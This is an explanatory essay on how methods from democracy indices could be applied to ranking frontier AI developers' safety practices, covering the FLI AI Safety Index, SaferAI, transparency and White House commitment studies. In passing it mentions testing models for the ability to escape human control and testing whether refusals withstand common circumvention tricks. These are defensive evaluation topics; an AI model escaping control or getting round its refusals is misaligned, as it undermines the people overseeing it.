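# Ranking Frontier AI Developers' Safety Practices with the Methods of Democracy Indices

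## Composite indices and the rankings compared

A composite index is a single score that combines many measurements of one broad concept. Economists use such indices for competitiveness and human development, and political scientists use them for democracy. Every year Freedom House, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) collect the judgments of people who know a country well, turn them into numbers, and rank countries by the results. Since 2023 several groups have attempted something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These groups score how carefully the companies behave, not how capable their models are. They look at what a company tests before a release, what it tells outsiders, and who can stop a launch.

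The oldest of the three democracy indices has been running for more than fifty years and the rankings of AI developers for about three, so the rankings have reason to borrow the indices' methods. It is less clear whether those methods still work on a handful of companies that disclose little and change every few months, and the answer differs for each step of building a ranking.

### From a concept to a score

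The standard manual on composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends composite indices for concepts that no single measurement can capture. It sets out ten steps for building one, beginning with a theoretical framework and ending with the presentation of the result. The steps in between include choosing data, filling gaps, weighting the indicators and testing robustness. The handbook's running example is a United Nations index of technological achievement, which combines statistics on patents per head, years of schooling and telephones.

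No published statistic measures how independent a court is or how cautious a company is, so experts have to judge. V-Dem gives the example of a legislature's power to investigate the government. It is easy to look up whether the legal right exists, but judging how far the legislature really uses it takes someone who knows the country. Similarly, anyone can check whether an AI developer has a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which AI risks it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Whether the company would hold back a profitable model because of that policy is a matter of judgment. Qualities such as independence and caution are latent traits, which nobody can observe directly and which experts infer from their signs. In expert coding, informed people score a case against a written scale.

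Suppose someone wants to compare two invented companies, Alder and Birch. The concept is care before the release of a new AI model, which is too vague to score, so the builder of the index breaks it into three indicators. An indicator is one question or measurement that experts score for every company, here from 0 to 4. Does the company test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results? Does it let outsiders test them before release? Does it protect employees who raise safety concerns? (A real index has dozens of indicators. It usually groups them into domains and scores each domain before forming the overall score.)

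The builder next gathers policies, test reports and news stories up to an evidence cut-off, the date after which new information no longer counts for that edition. Alder has a long test report, two outside testing firms with full access and a strong whistleblower policy, but a newspaper reported that it threatened to sue an engineer who complained. Birch has a thinner report, one outside tester with a few days' access to the model, and a complaints line that employees actually use. Two experts read this evidence and agree on nearly everything, but they differ on Alder's treatment of its staff. One gives it a 2 based on the policy, and the other gives it a 0 because of the newspaper report, so the builder records the average, 1.

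| Indicator (0 to 4) | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities and publishes the results | 4 | 3 |
| Lets outsiders test before release | 4 | 2 |
| Protects employees who raise concerns | 1 | 3 |
| **Average of the three** | **3.0** | **2.7** |
| **Lowest of the three** | **1** | **2** |

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines the indicators into one score. With a plain average, Alder scores 3.0 and Birch 2.7. The builder has also announced bands, which are named categories assigned to scores by a stated rule: "strong" for 3 or above, "partial" for at least 2 but below 3, and "weak" below 2. Alder is therefore strong and Birch partial. If the builder had instead scored each company by its worst practice, Alder would drop to 1 and be "weak", while Birch, with a 2, would stay "partial" and rank first. The ranking would reverse without any change in the companies'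 practices because the two rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. The experts' judgments matter as much as the formula here. If the expert who trusted the policy had believed the newspaper instead, Alder's average would have fallen to 2.7, putting it level with Birch and in the same band.

Statistics alone can't settle these choices. The OECD handbook describes building an index as closer to craftsmanship than to following universally accepted scientific rules. It also warns that a total can hide a serious failing in one dimension, as Alder's average does. Sharpe (2004), quoted in the handbook, describes "non-aggregators" who accept a good set of indicators but would not combine them, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. Aggregators answer that a total captures something real and attracts the attention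 of journalists and, through them, policymakers. Both camps have a point, which is a reason to publish the indicators along with the total.

### The three democracy indices

Freedom in the World comes from Freedom House, a non-profit in Washington that also campaigns for democracy. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, the first edition covered 1972 and the report now appears annually. The 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories during 2025. Freedom House scores each on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100 points, and rates it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It lists policymakers, the media, international corporations, activists and human rights defenders among the report's users.

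V-Dem is an academic project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It has published a yearly report since 2017, but its main product is the underlying dataset, which V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers for free and which includes 531 of V-Dem's own indicators. Its coverage depends on what is counted. Version 16, released in March 2026, has scores for 179 countries for 2025, according to V-Dem. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) gives 182 countries for the online tools, which cover 1900 to 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 202 countries and territories since 1789, including some that no longer exist. V-Dem publishes five democracy indices instead of a single score, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and based on a different idea of democracy. The yearly report relies mostly on the Liberal Democracy Index, which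 covers checks on the government and the rule of law as well as free elections. The size of the dataset makes it best suited to researchers, though V-Dem also writes for policymakers.

The EIU is the research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*. Its index began in 2006 as an article for one of the magazine's annual publications and now comes out yearly. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. The index grows out of a commercial service that sells country analysis to banks, governments and multinational companies, and the report partly advertises that service. Anyone can download the summary, but the full report may require a subscription.

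Legislators also read these indices. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) presents all three to the US Congress, along with a German index, and cautions that the rankings are not necessarily comparable. For example, the EIU classes Guyana as a flawed democracy, Freedom House as Free, and V-Dem as an electoral autocracy.

In spring 2026, Semafor's *Democracy improves globally though gains are uneven, report says* (2026) contrasted the EIU's finding that nearly 75% of countries had held steady or improved with V-Dem's conclusion, published a month earlier, that fifty years of global democratic gains were almost gone. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the two measured. The EIU counted countries over a single year, while Nord and colleagues at V-Dem weighted countries by population and compared the level of democracy with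 that of 1978. For the single year, V-Dem also found the vast majority of countries relatively stable.

The indices disagree about how far democracy in the United States declined. For 2025, the EIU lowered the country's score by 0.2 points, or 2% of the scale, and its rank fell from 28th to 34th. V-Dem lowered its Liberal Democracy Index score from 0.75 to 0.57, or 18% of the scale, and ranked it 51st. Some of that gap must come from what each index contains, since the EIU also scores political culture and participation, but some looks like a real disagreement about how well American institutions held up. Experienced organisations differ this much over one of the most closely watched countries in the world, so a single ranking of secretive companies deserves at least as much caution.

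### The rankings of AI developers

The best-known ranking is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth, *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and was still listed on FLI's homepage in early December. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A panel of seven outside experts graded them from A to F using 37 indicators in six domains, and no company scored above a C+. Like Freedom House, FLI campaigns for a cause. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. The grades may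 still be right, but this is a reason to want the evidence behind them made public.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on their risk management, which covers how they identify, analyse and treat the dangers of their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators. It measures what developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and users, so a company can earn points for describing a bad practice honestly. AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, is closer to one informed person's scorecard of what AI companies should do to avert catastrophe.

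All of these rate companies, or at least what companies say about themselves, while other projects rate models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came out worst. A ranking of models might serve as a check on a ranking of companies, but it can't replace one, because a careful company can release a model that misbehaves and a careless company can release one that behaves well by luck.

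### Who would use such a ranking, and two doubts

A hospital or bank that buys access to an AI model has no practical way to inspect the developer. It is in a similar position to the EIU's clients, who want to know the risks before they invest in a country. For these clients, the EIU compares its democracy scores with its own ratings of operational risk, and it reports that the risks of doing business are low where institutions are good. Investors in an AI company have a similar interest because they would bear part of the cost of a serious accident. Regulators with few staff could use a ranking to decide which developers to examine first. Engineers with several job offers may care which employer takes safety seriously, which gives companies that compete for scarce talent a motive to score well.

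The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that an index can counter this through reputational pressure by making companies' practices visible and comparable. Democracy rankings do bring countries publicity. When the Philippines fell 11 places to 62nd in the EIU's ranking, the fall was the headline of BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026), although the country's score had dropped by only 0.33 points out of 10. The evidence of such pressure on AI companies is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that its questionnaire for companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and more companies answer it now than at the start. But Tegmark is not a neutral source, and FLI reported in the same edition of the index that, despite any pressure from it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind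 and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems came near certain danger thresholds.

More fundamentally, outsiders may not be able to see enough of an AI developer to score it at all. Even in a repressive state, they can learn from elections, court cases, exiles' accounts and foreign reporting, and Freedom House draws on contacts inside the countries it scores. Much of what matters about an AI developer, such as test results it chose not to publish or the internal debate before a launch, is known only within the company, and four of the nine companies did not answer FLI's questionnaire. The OECD handbook warns that ignoring aspects of performance that are difficult to measure can lead to inappropriate policies, and such aspects may make up most of what an AI safety ranking needs to assess.

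Another worry is that AI developers change faster than countries do. V-Dem finds most countries about as democratic in 2025 as they were in 2015, so a democracy index that is a few months old still describes a country fairly well. In the seven months between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition on 3 June 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), which also covers new models from Meta and from SpaceXAI, the company that the index lists as xAI. A new model may not change a developer's safety practices, but developers do much of their testing and disclosure release by release, so every launch adds evidence that the published grade leaves out.

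## Deciding which practices to measure

Before scoring companies, the builder of an index has to decide which practices count as safety practices and which facts would show that a company follows them. Freedom House, V-Dem and the EIU had to make the same kind of decision about democracy, and did so in quite different ways.

### How the democracy indices choose their questions

The questions in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* (2026) come largely from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ten of the 25 concern political rights, such as whether free and fair elections produced the current head of government. The other 15 concern civil liberties, from freedom of expression to personal autonomy. Analysts are guided by sub-questions, which for the head of government's election include whether respected monitors approved the vote and whether officials reported the results honestly.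 Analysts consider both law and practice but put more emphasis on practice. They rate the freedom people enjoy rather than the government's performance, so an insurgent group that terrorises voters can lower a country's score.

V-Dem derives its indicators from theory. In the literature on democracy, Coppedge and colleagues found seven principles, each a different understanding of rule by the people, and V-Dem has an index for five of them. They found no defensible way to measure the other two, majority rule and the sharing of power with political minorities, in full. V-Dem divides each principle into more specific parts. The liberal principle, for example, is about protecting individuals and minorities from the state and from the majority. It has three parts, which are equality before the law and individual liberty, the courts' checks on the executive, and the legislature's checks on the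 executive, and V-Dem measures them with 23 indicators. To qualify, an indicator must relate to some property of democracy, bring politics closer to rule by the people, and be measurable in different countries and periods. Where V-Dem has data on both law and practice, its indices rely mainly on practice.

The EIU scores countries on 60 questions, each with two or three permitted answers. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, 12 cover elections and pluralism, 14 the functioning of government, nine participation, eight political culture and 17 civil liberties. Experts answer most of them, but some answers come from opinion surveys. Where a country has no survey, the EIU uses expert assessments and results from similar countries. Including political culture can make a real difference to a country's score. In 2025 the Philippines scored 7.83 for elections and 4.38 for political culture,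 as BusinessWorld reported. Because the EIU averages its five categories, raising culture to the level of elections would add about 0.7 points to the country's total, twice the fall that moved it down 11 places.

V-Dem leaves political culture out of its indices. Coppedge and colleagues treat attitudes as a possible cause of democracy rather than part of it. If the score included attitudes, it would correlate with them by construction, which is a problem for anyone studying what causes democracy. An index of AI developers would have the same problem if it scored what a company's leaders believe.

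### Too wide, too narrow or counted twice

The best-known guide to such choices is by the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen (2002). *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* recommends their framework to designers of new measures. Munck and Verkuilen compared the existing democracy indices and concluded that none dealt satisfactorily with all three of definition, measurement and aggregation. Some of the faults they described arise before scoring begins. A definition can be too broad. If it makes a market economy part of democracy, researchers can't use the index to test whether markets help democracy. A definition can also be too narrow, as when it covers competition between parties but ignores who may vote. Two indicators can also measure the same thing under different names, so that it counts twice.

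Freedom House's questions show how easily an index can double count. Suppose rigged elections reduce a country's scores for electing its head of government and its legislature from 4 to 1 each, a loss of six points. Freedom House also scores whether a freely elected head of government and legislature determine policy, and it normally caps that score at the average of the two election scores. A country that had a 4 on that question would lose at least three more points. The cap is logical, because freely elected representatives can't be governing if the elections were rigged. But the country would lose at least nine points out of 100 over one rigged round of voting, and a user who treats the 25 questions as separate pieces of evidence would overestimate how much went wrong.

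### What the AI Safety Index covers

The Future of Life Institute divides its 37 indicators among the domains of risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The domains group indicators by topic rather than by the kind of fact they record, so most domains mix what developers promise with what they do.

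| Kind of fact | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | 10 | Four parts of a safety framework (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk); existential safety strategy; company structure and mandate; openness and quality of the whistleblowing policy (two indicators); EU code of practice; Seoul safety commitments |
| Procedures carried out | 17 | Tests for dangerous abilities; efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in those tests; trials of how far a model helps people do harm; independent review of test results; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws; protection against harmful retraining; watermarking; user privacy; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; publication of models' standing instructions; publication of their intended behaviour; reporting to the G7; incident reporting; answering FLI's survey |
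| Observed outcomes | 6 | Four benchmarks of model behaviour; major incidents and the company's response; whistleblowing track record |
| Public positions | 3 | Leaders' statements on extreme risks; engagement with safety regulation; endorsement of the October 2025 superintelligence statement |
| Mixed | 1 | Military use, which covers both the contracts and the policies that govern them |

Other people would sort a few of these differently. Incident reporting, for example, covers both promises and past conduct. But on any reasonable sorting, outcomes are a small part of the list, and most of them are benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves in standard tests rather than what happened to the people who used it.

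The faults Munck and Verkuilen describe all appear here to some degree. The concept is wide enough to include both user privacy and biological weapons, and a company could protect the first superbly while being reckless about the second. FLI describes current harms as a domain of demonstrated outcomes, not commitments or processes, yet it includes watermarking and military policy. The list of indicators is also too narrow in places. It has none for how well a company protects its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model, because companies rarely disclose this. Signing safety commitments can also be counted twice. It earns credit under information sharing, and reviewers gave companies without a safety framework some credit for it in the safety framework domain.

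### Promises, procedures and results

Written commitments are the easiest to score because everyone can read the same document, but companies don't always keep them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point to xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. Similarly, FLI's reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

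Outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they depend on luck and the number of users. A company with a billion users will probably face more lawsuits than an equally careful company with a million. The worst dangers have also produced very few incidents to count. A company controls its procedures, and outsiders can sometimes check them, though showing that good procedures reduce harm requires separate evidence.

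The preference for practice over law in Freedom House and V-Dem therefore seems right for AI developers too, except for commitments about situations that haven't arisen yet, such as what a company will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Until then there is no practice to observe, so the written promise is the best evidence available. The promise may also have legal force, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note.

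Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored only these written frameworks, covering the twelve companies that had published one by October 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under the same four headings that FLI uses as its safety framework indicators. One criterion, for example, requires a company to state, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept.

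In the revised 2026 version of the paper, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision from every framework would score 54%. In the original version, scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the combined best was 52%. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* (2026) quotes SaferAI's ratings page as giving a top score of 35% and a combined best of 53%, so the results have hardly changed. They are somewhat dated because the revised paper still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. FLI mentions a further update to SaferAI's ratings in July.

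Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, in which 100% means exemplary in every respect, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean its framework lacks two thirds of what a decent one needs. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk. A criterion that every company fails doesn't help rank them, but it's worth keeping because it shows a gap across the industry.

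The wording of a criterion can change the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that eight of twelve companies have policies that include conditions for halting development, while Stelling and colleagues concluded that most companies lack clear, binding commitments to halt. The two findings are compatible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recorded only whether a policy contains the element, and a yes-or-no indicator of that kind would have given all eight companies full marks. Stelling and colleagues gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

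The choice of documents matters as well. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. They attribute the difference to their exclusive focus on frameworks. Meta's contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases, and the research and model cards that other rankings count did not help it here. Someone who wants to know which company has promised the most should use the SaferAI figures. They are much less useful for finding out which company is the most careful. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but a ranking is better off without such ties.)

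### Three indicators that people could reasonably reject

FLI added military use to the index in 2026. The case for measuring it is that mistakes in war kill people, and a developer may know little about what its customer is doing. When journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use was within the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

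However, people disagree about whether selling AI to an army is bad. V-Dem requires that more of an indicator should mean more democracy. Military work fails the equivalent test for safety, because someone who wants democracies to have the best weapons would count a defence contract in a company's favour. FLI's reviewers also applied the indicator unevenly. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although FLI reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also sought defence partnerships. (Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain, a B-.) A better indicator would cover the safeguards around a contract instead of the contract itself, because people who disagree about military work could score the safeguards the same way. Examples include whether the company can find out how a military customer uses its model and whether it can cut off access.

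Answering FLI's own survey is a stranger thing to reward. Freedom House does not give countries points for responding to it. The survey is useful because its 35 questions cover matters that companies seldom publish, including their financial ties to outside testers, and a company that answers is being more open than one that refuses. But the answers already help the company wherever they supply evidence for another indicator, so credit for taking part counts the same openness twice. It also mixes up safety with willingness to cooperate with one campaigning organisation. A company that published all the same facts on its website would still lose credit for not answering the survey. It would be cleaner to list who answered next to the ranking and leave participation out of the score.

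The October 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. FLI itself organised the statement. One argument for including it is that a company that publicly supports a ban on its own most ambitious project has accepted a constraint that could set it back a great deal. Another is that its leaders' attitude to limits may well affect how they behave under pressure, which is roughly the argument for including political culture in a democracy index.

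V-Dem's argument against it is that an attitude may cause careful conduct without being careful conduct. A developer could test thoroughly, restrict access to its models and still think that a ban would let someone worse take the lead, while another could sign the statement without changing its conduct. FLI also reports that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how these companies behave commercially and towards legislation, which further weakens the case for scoring endorsement. Endorsement of the statement belongs in a separate list of policy positions, where readers who agree with FLI can look it up. There is a good case for scoring lobbying, however, because a company that helps to defeat a safety law also changes what its competitors may do.

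### One indicator written out in full

Even a well-chosen indicator fails if experts read its scale differently. Stelling and colleagues give a criterion 25% if a framework "partially" addresses it and 50% if it does so "moderately", and they admit that the boundary isn't always sharp. In V-Dem, too, one expert's 1 may be another's 0, according to *The Methodology of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2018). Careful wording prevents some of these differences, and statistics can correct some of them afterwards.

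Here is a possible indicator for independent testing, with a question, definitions and ordered answers as in V-Dem's questionnaires. The question is: *how thoroughly did an independent organisation test the company's most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release?*

Release means the first day customers outside the company could use the model. An organisation is independent if the developer owns no part of it, appoints nobody to run it and supplied less than a fifth of its income in the previous year. Dangerous abilities are those that help with biological or chemical weapons, with attacks on computer systems or with escaping human control, and a test of any one counts. A developer reaches a level only if a single organisation's test meets the conditions of that level and every level below it.

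| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No independent organisation tested the model before release. |
| 1 | An independent organisation tested the model before release. |
| 2 | The organisation had at least ten working days with a version of the model that lacked its trained refusals. |
| 3 | The developer agreed in writing that the organisation could publish its findings without approval, and the organisation published them within 30 days of release. |
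| 4 | The developer had the findings before release and, by release day, published what it had done about each danger in them, or stated that there were none. |

The step from 0 to 1 depends on a name and a date. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and without the definition of release, experts could easily disagree about whether to count it. Under that definition, such a test counts because no customer had the model yet. Employees' use of an untested model poses a real danger to them and to others, but that needs a separate indicator. The income limit settles another likely dispute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and one expert might think any payment destroys independence while another sees it as an ordinary fee.

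For level 2, FLI's own definition of outside testing requires "meaningful access", which two sensible people could interpret very differently. Ten working days is an arbitrary threshold, but they would agree on whether a developer had met it. The version without refusals matters because testers learn little about whether a model can help with a weapon if it refuses to try.

Level 3 requires both the right to publish and actual publication. With only the right, experts would have to guess whether a silent tester had found nothing or felt under pressure, and with only publication, a developer could allow just the flattering reports to appear. Testers may still leave out details that would help an attacker, as long as they make that decision themselves. Level 4 connects the test to the launch. It relies on comparing a list of dangers with a list of responses, because anyone can make that comparison,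 whereas nobody can observe whether the company "took the findings seriously".

Birch, the invented company whose only outside tester had a few days with the model, would get a 1 on this scale. Alder gave two firms full access, but it would also get a 1 if they had the model for less than ten working days. Otherwise it would get at least a 2, and whether it scored higher would depend on its testers' contracts and reports.

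The drawback of such a precise indicator is that an incompetent tester can satisfy every condition. V-Dem deals with a similar problem by having its own staff code factual indicators and trying to find at least five experts per country to code evaluative ones. An index of AI developers could likewise have staff score the indicator above and experts judge how good the testing was.

### Should weaker developers face a lower standard?

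Freedom House applies the same standards to rich and poor countries. FLI also gives its reviewers absolute standards, which don't vary with a company's size or location. But AI developers' models differ enormously in how much damage they could do. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, according to FLI. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when FLI selected its companies in April 2026. It seems odd to demand equally strong protection for both companies' models, and expensive safeguards on a fairly harmless model may improve its developer's grade without reducing risk. Several companies' frameworks already require stronger security measures only once a model's abilities reach a threshold.

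Testing is the main way to establish how dangerous a model is, so an index that assumed little-tested models were weak would hold the companies that tested least to the easiest standard. Abilities can also jump from one model to the next, and a company without a safety team can't build one in the week before a launch. The index also shouldn't measure a model's danger relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies now make release decisions depend on how risky their rivals' models are, and warn that this could set off a race to the bottom. A ranking that also judged danger by comparison with rivals would encourage this.

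The best compromise is probably to divide the indicators into two groups. Every developer should have to test its models, let outsiders check them, report incidents and protect staff who raise concerns, because these practices reveal how dangerous a model is. The required strength of other safeguards, such as security against theft of the model weights or barriers to misuse, would then depend on the test results. This leaves open how to treat a company that publishes none. Dividing the indicators would help some weaker developers a little but would be hardest on the leaders. Anthropic could have the best practices of any company and still fall short of what a model like Mythos requires.

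## Scoring companies that disclose little

An expert can score independent testing only after finding out who tested the model, for how long and under what contract. Governments would also rather withhold information from the experts who score states, but those experts have far more people to ask.

### What an outsider can learn

Someone who wants to know whether an election was fair can ask voters, officials, foreign monitors and the losing candidates. These people want different things, so if the government lies, somebody usually has the knowledge and the motive to contradict it. An AI developer's employees have the knowledge, but many have signed confidentiality agreements and own shares in the company.

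Most evidence about a developer comes from the developer, in model cards, policies, research papers and answers to surveys. Leaks and lawsuits are the main exceptions. FLI credits investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. Its reviewers also drew on a family's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, and on a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Courts can force a company to hand over documents, which no index can do. But a lawsuit requires a victim who can sue, and it may come too late for the edition of the index that should have counted it.

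Democracy indices also have to score states that disclose little, such as North Korea, which has no independent press, courts or opposition. They can do so partly because a secretive state can't be fully democratic. Freedom House asks whether the media are free and whether the government operates openly, so a government that shuts out observers loses points whatever it is hiding. For other questions, the indices rely on exiles, foreign reporters and specialists, and V-Dem asks its experts how confident they are in each answer. Treating secrecy as evidence of poor performance works less well for companies, because a company could protect its model weights very well without disclosing how.

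Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, even if its developer discloses little. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting round them. The developer doesn't have to cooperate, just as researchers can study North Korea's prison camps from satellite photographs without the government's cooperation. But because the tests start after release, they can't show whether the company would have held back a model that failed.

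### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the most detailed picture of what developers tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Only nine indicators are unchanged from 2024, and many are now stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of several capabilities, but it must now list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

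Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator. Seven agreed, or 30%, compared with 74% the year before. Some of the others never replied, one said its staff were too busy, and one said it wasn't an AI developer. The index team considered six of the companies that sent no report too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Every company could then contest its results and add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

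| Who wrote the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| The index team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25 |

The overall average was 41. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they put information into those reports that nobody could have found elsewhere. The first group also includes IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, and businesses ask more questions than consumers do. Without these three, the group's average drops to 36.5. Wan and colleagues also compared the groups on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable model weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of those six points and the others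 earned 3.5, so the companies that declined to write one seem to be somewhat more secretive in general.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stricter questions and a different set of companies explain only part of the fall. Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, but not in 2025, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of words) and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. The December 2025 edition is the latest that Stanford CRFM lists.

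For a safety ranking, the most worrying gap is that companies publish much less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies released results showing what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Companies can win customers by publishing good capability scores, but they may face lawsuits if they publish evidence of danger.

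Companies give reasons for disclosing little. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic responded to 27 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information. Wan and colleagues answer that IBM earned every point for what goes into its model, so secrecy is largely a choice. That is a fair reply to companies that disclose nothing. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that spends far more on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it was built.

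### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether all 16 had kept these commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored zero on any indicator for which they found no adequate evidence.

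The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, compared with 89.4% for the transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as "empowering" a safety team.

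The study left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Wang and colleagues considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score, but it means relying on companies' own accounts of their conduct. They also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of what companies can document in their own favour. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything.

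The low scores for protecting model weights had risen a year later, when eight of 13 companies in the transparency index described their measures against theft well enough to earn the point. The two samples of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed the information because they were asked for it as part of the index. FLI could now reconsider its decision to leave the subject out of its indicators.

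### Asking the companies directly

FLI emailed its survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Nearly half of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover external testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and FLI published their answers in full. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

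The five companies that answered also took the top five places in the ranking. Answering may have raised their scores, or careful companies may simply be more willing to answer. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4, only slightly above the 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. xAI fell three places in the edition in which it stopped answering, but reviewers also had reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

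Disclosing information can even hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after it started using models internally. The testing came after, so FLI recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of broad internal use before it begins. FLI gave no other company that advice, although some of the others may well do the same thing or worse. OpenAI still got a C+ for risk assessment, but companies that read the report would have a good argument for leaving that question blank next time.

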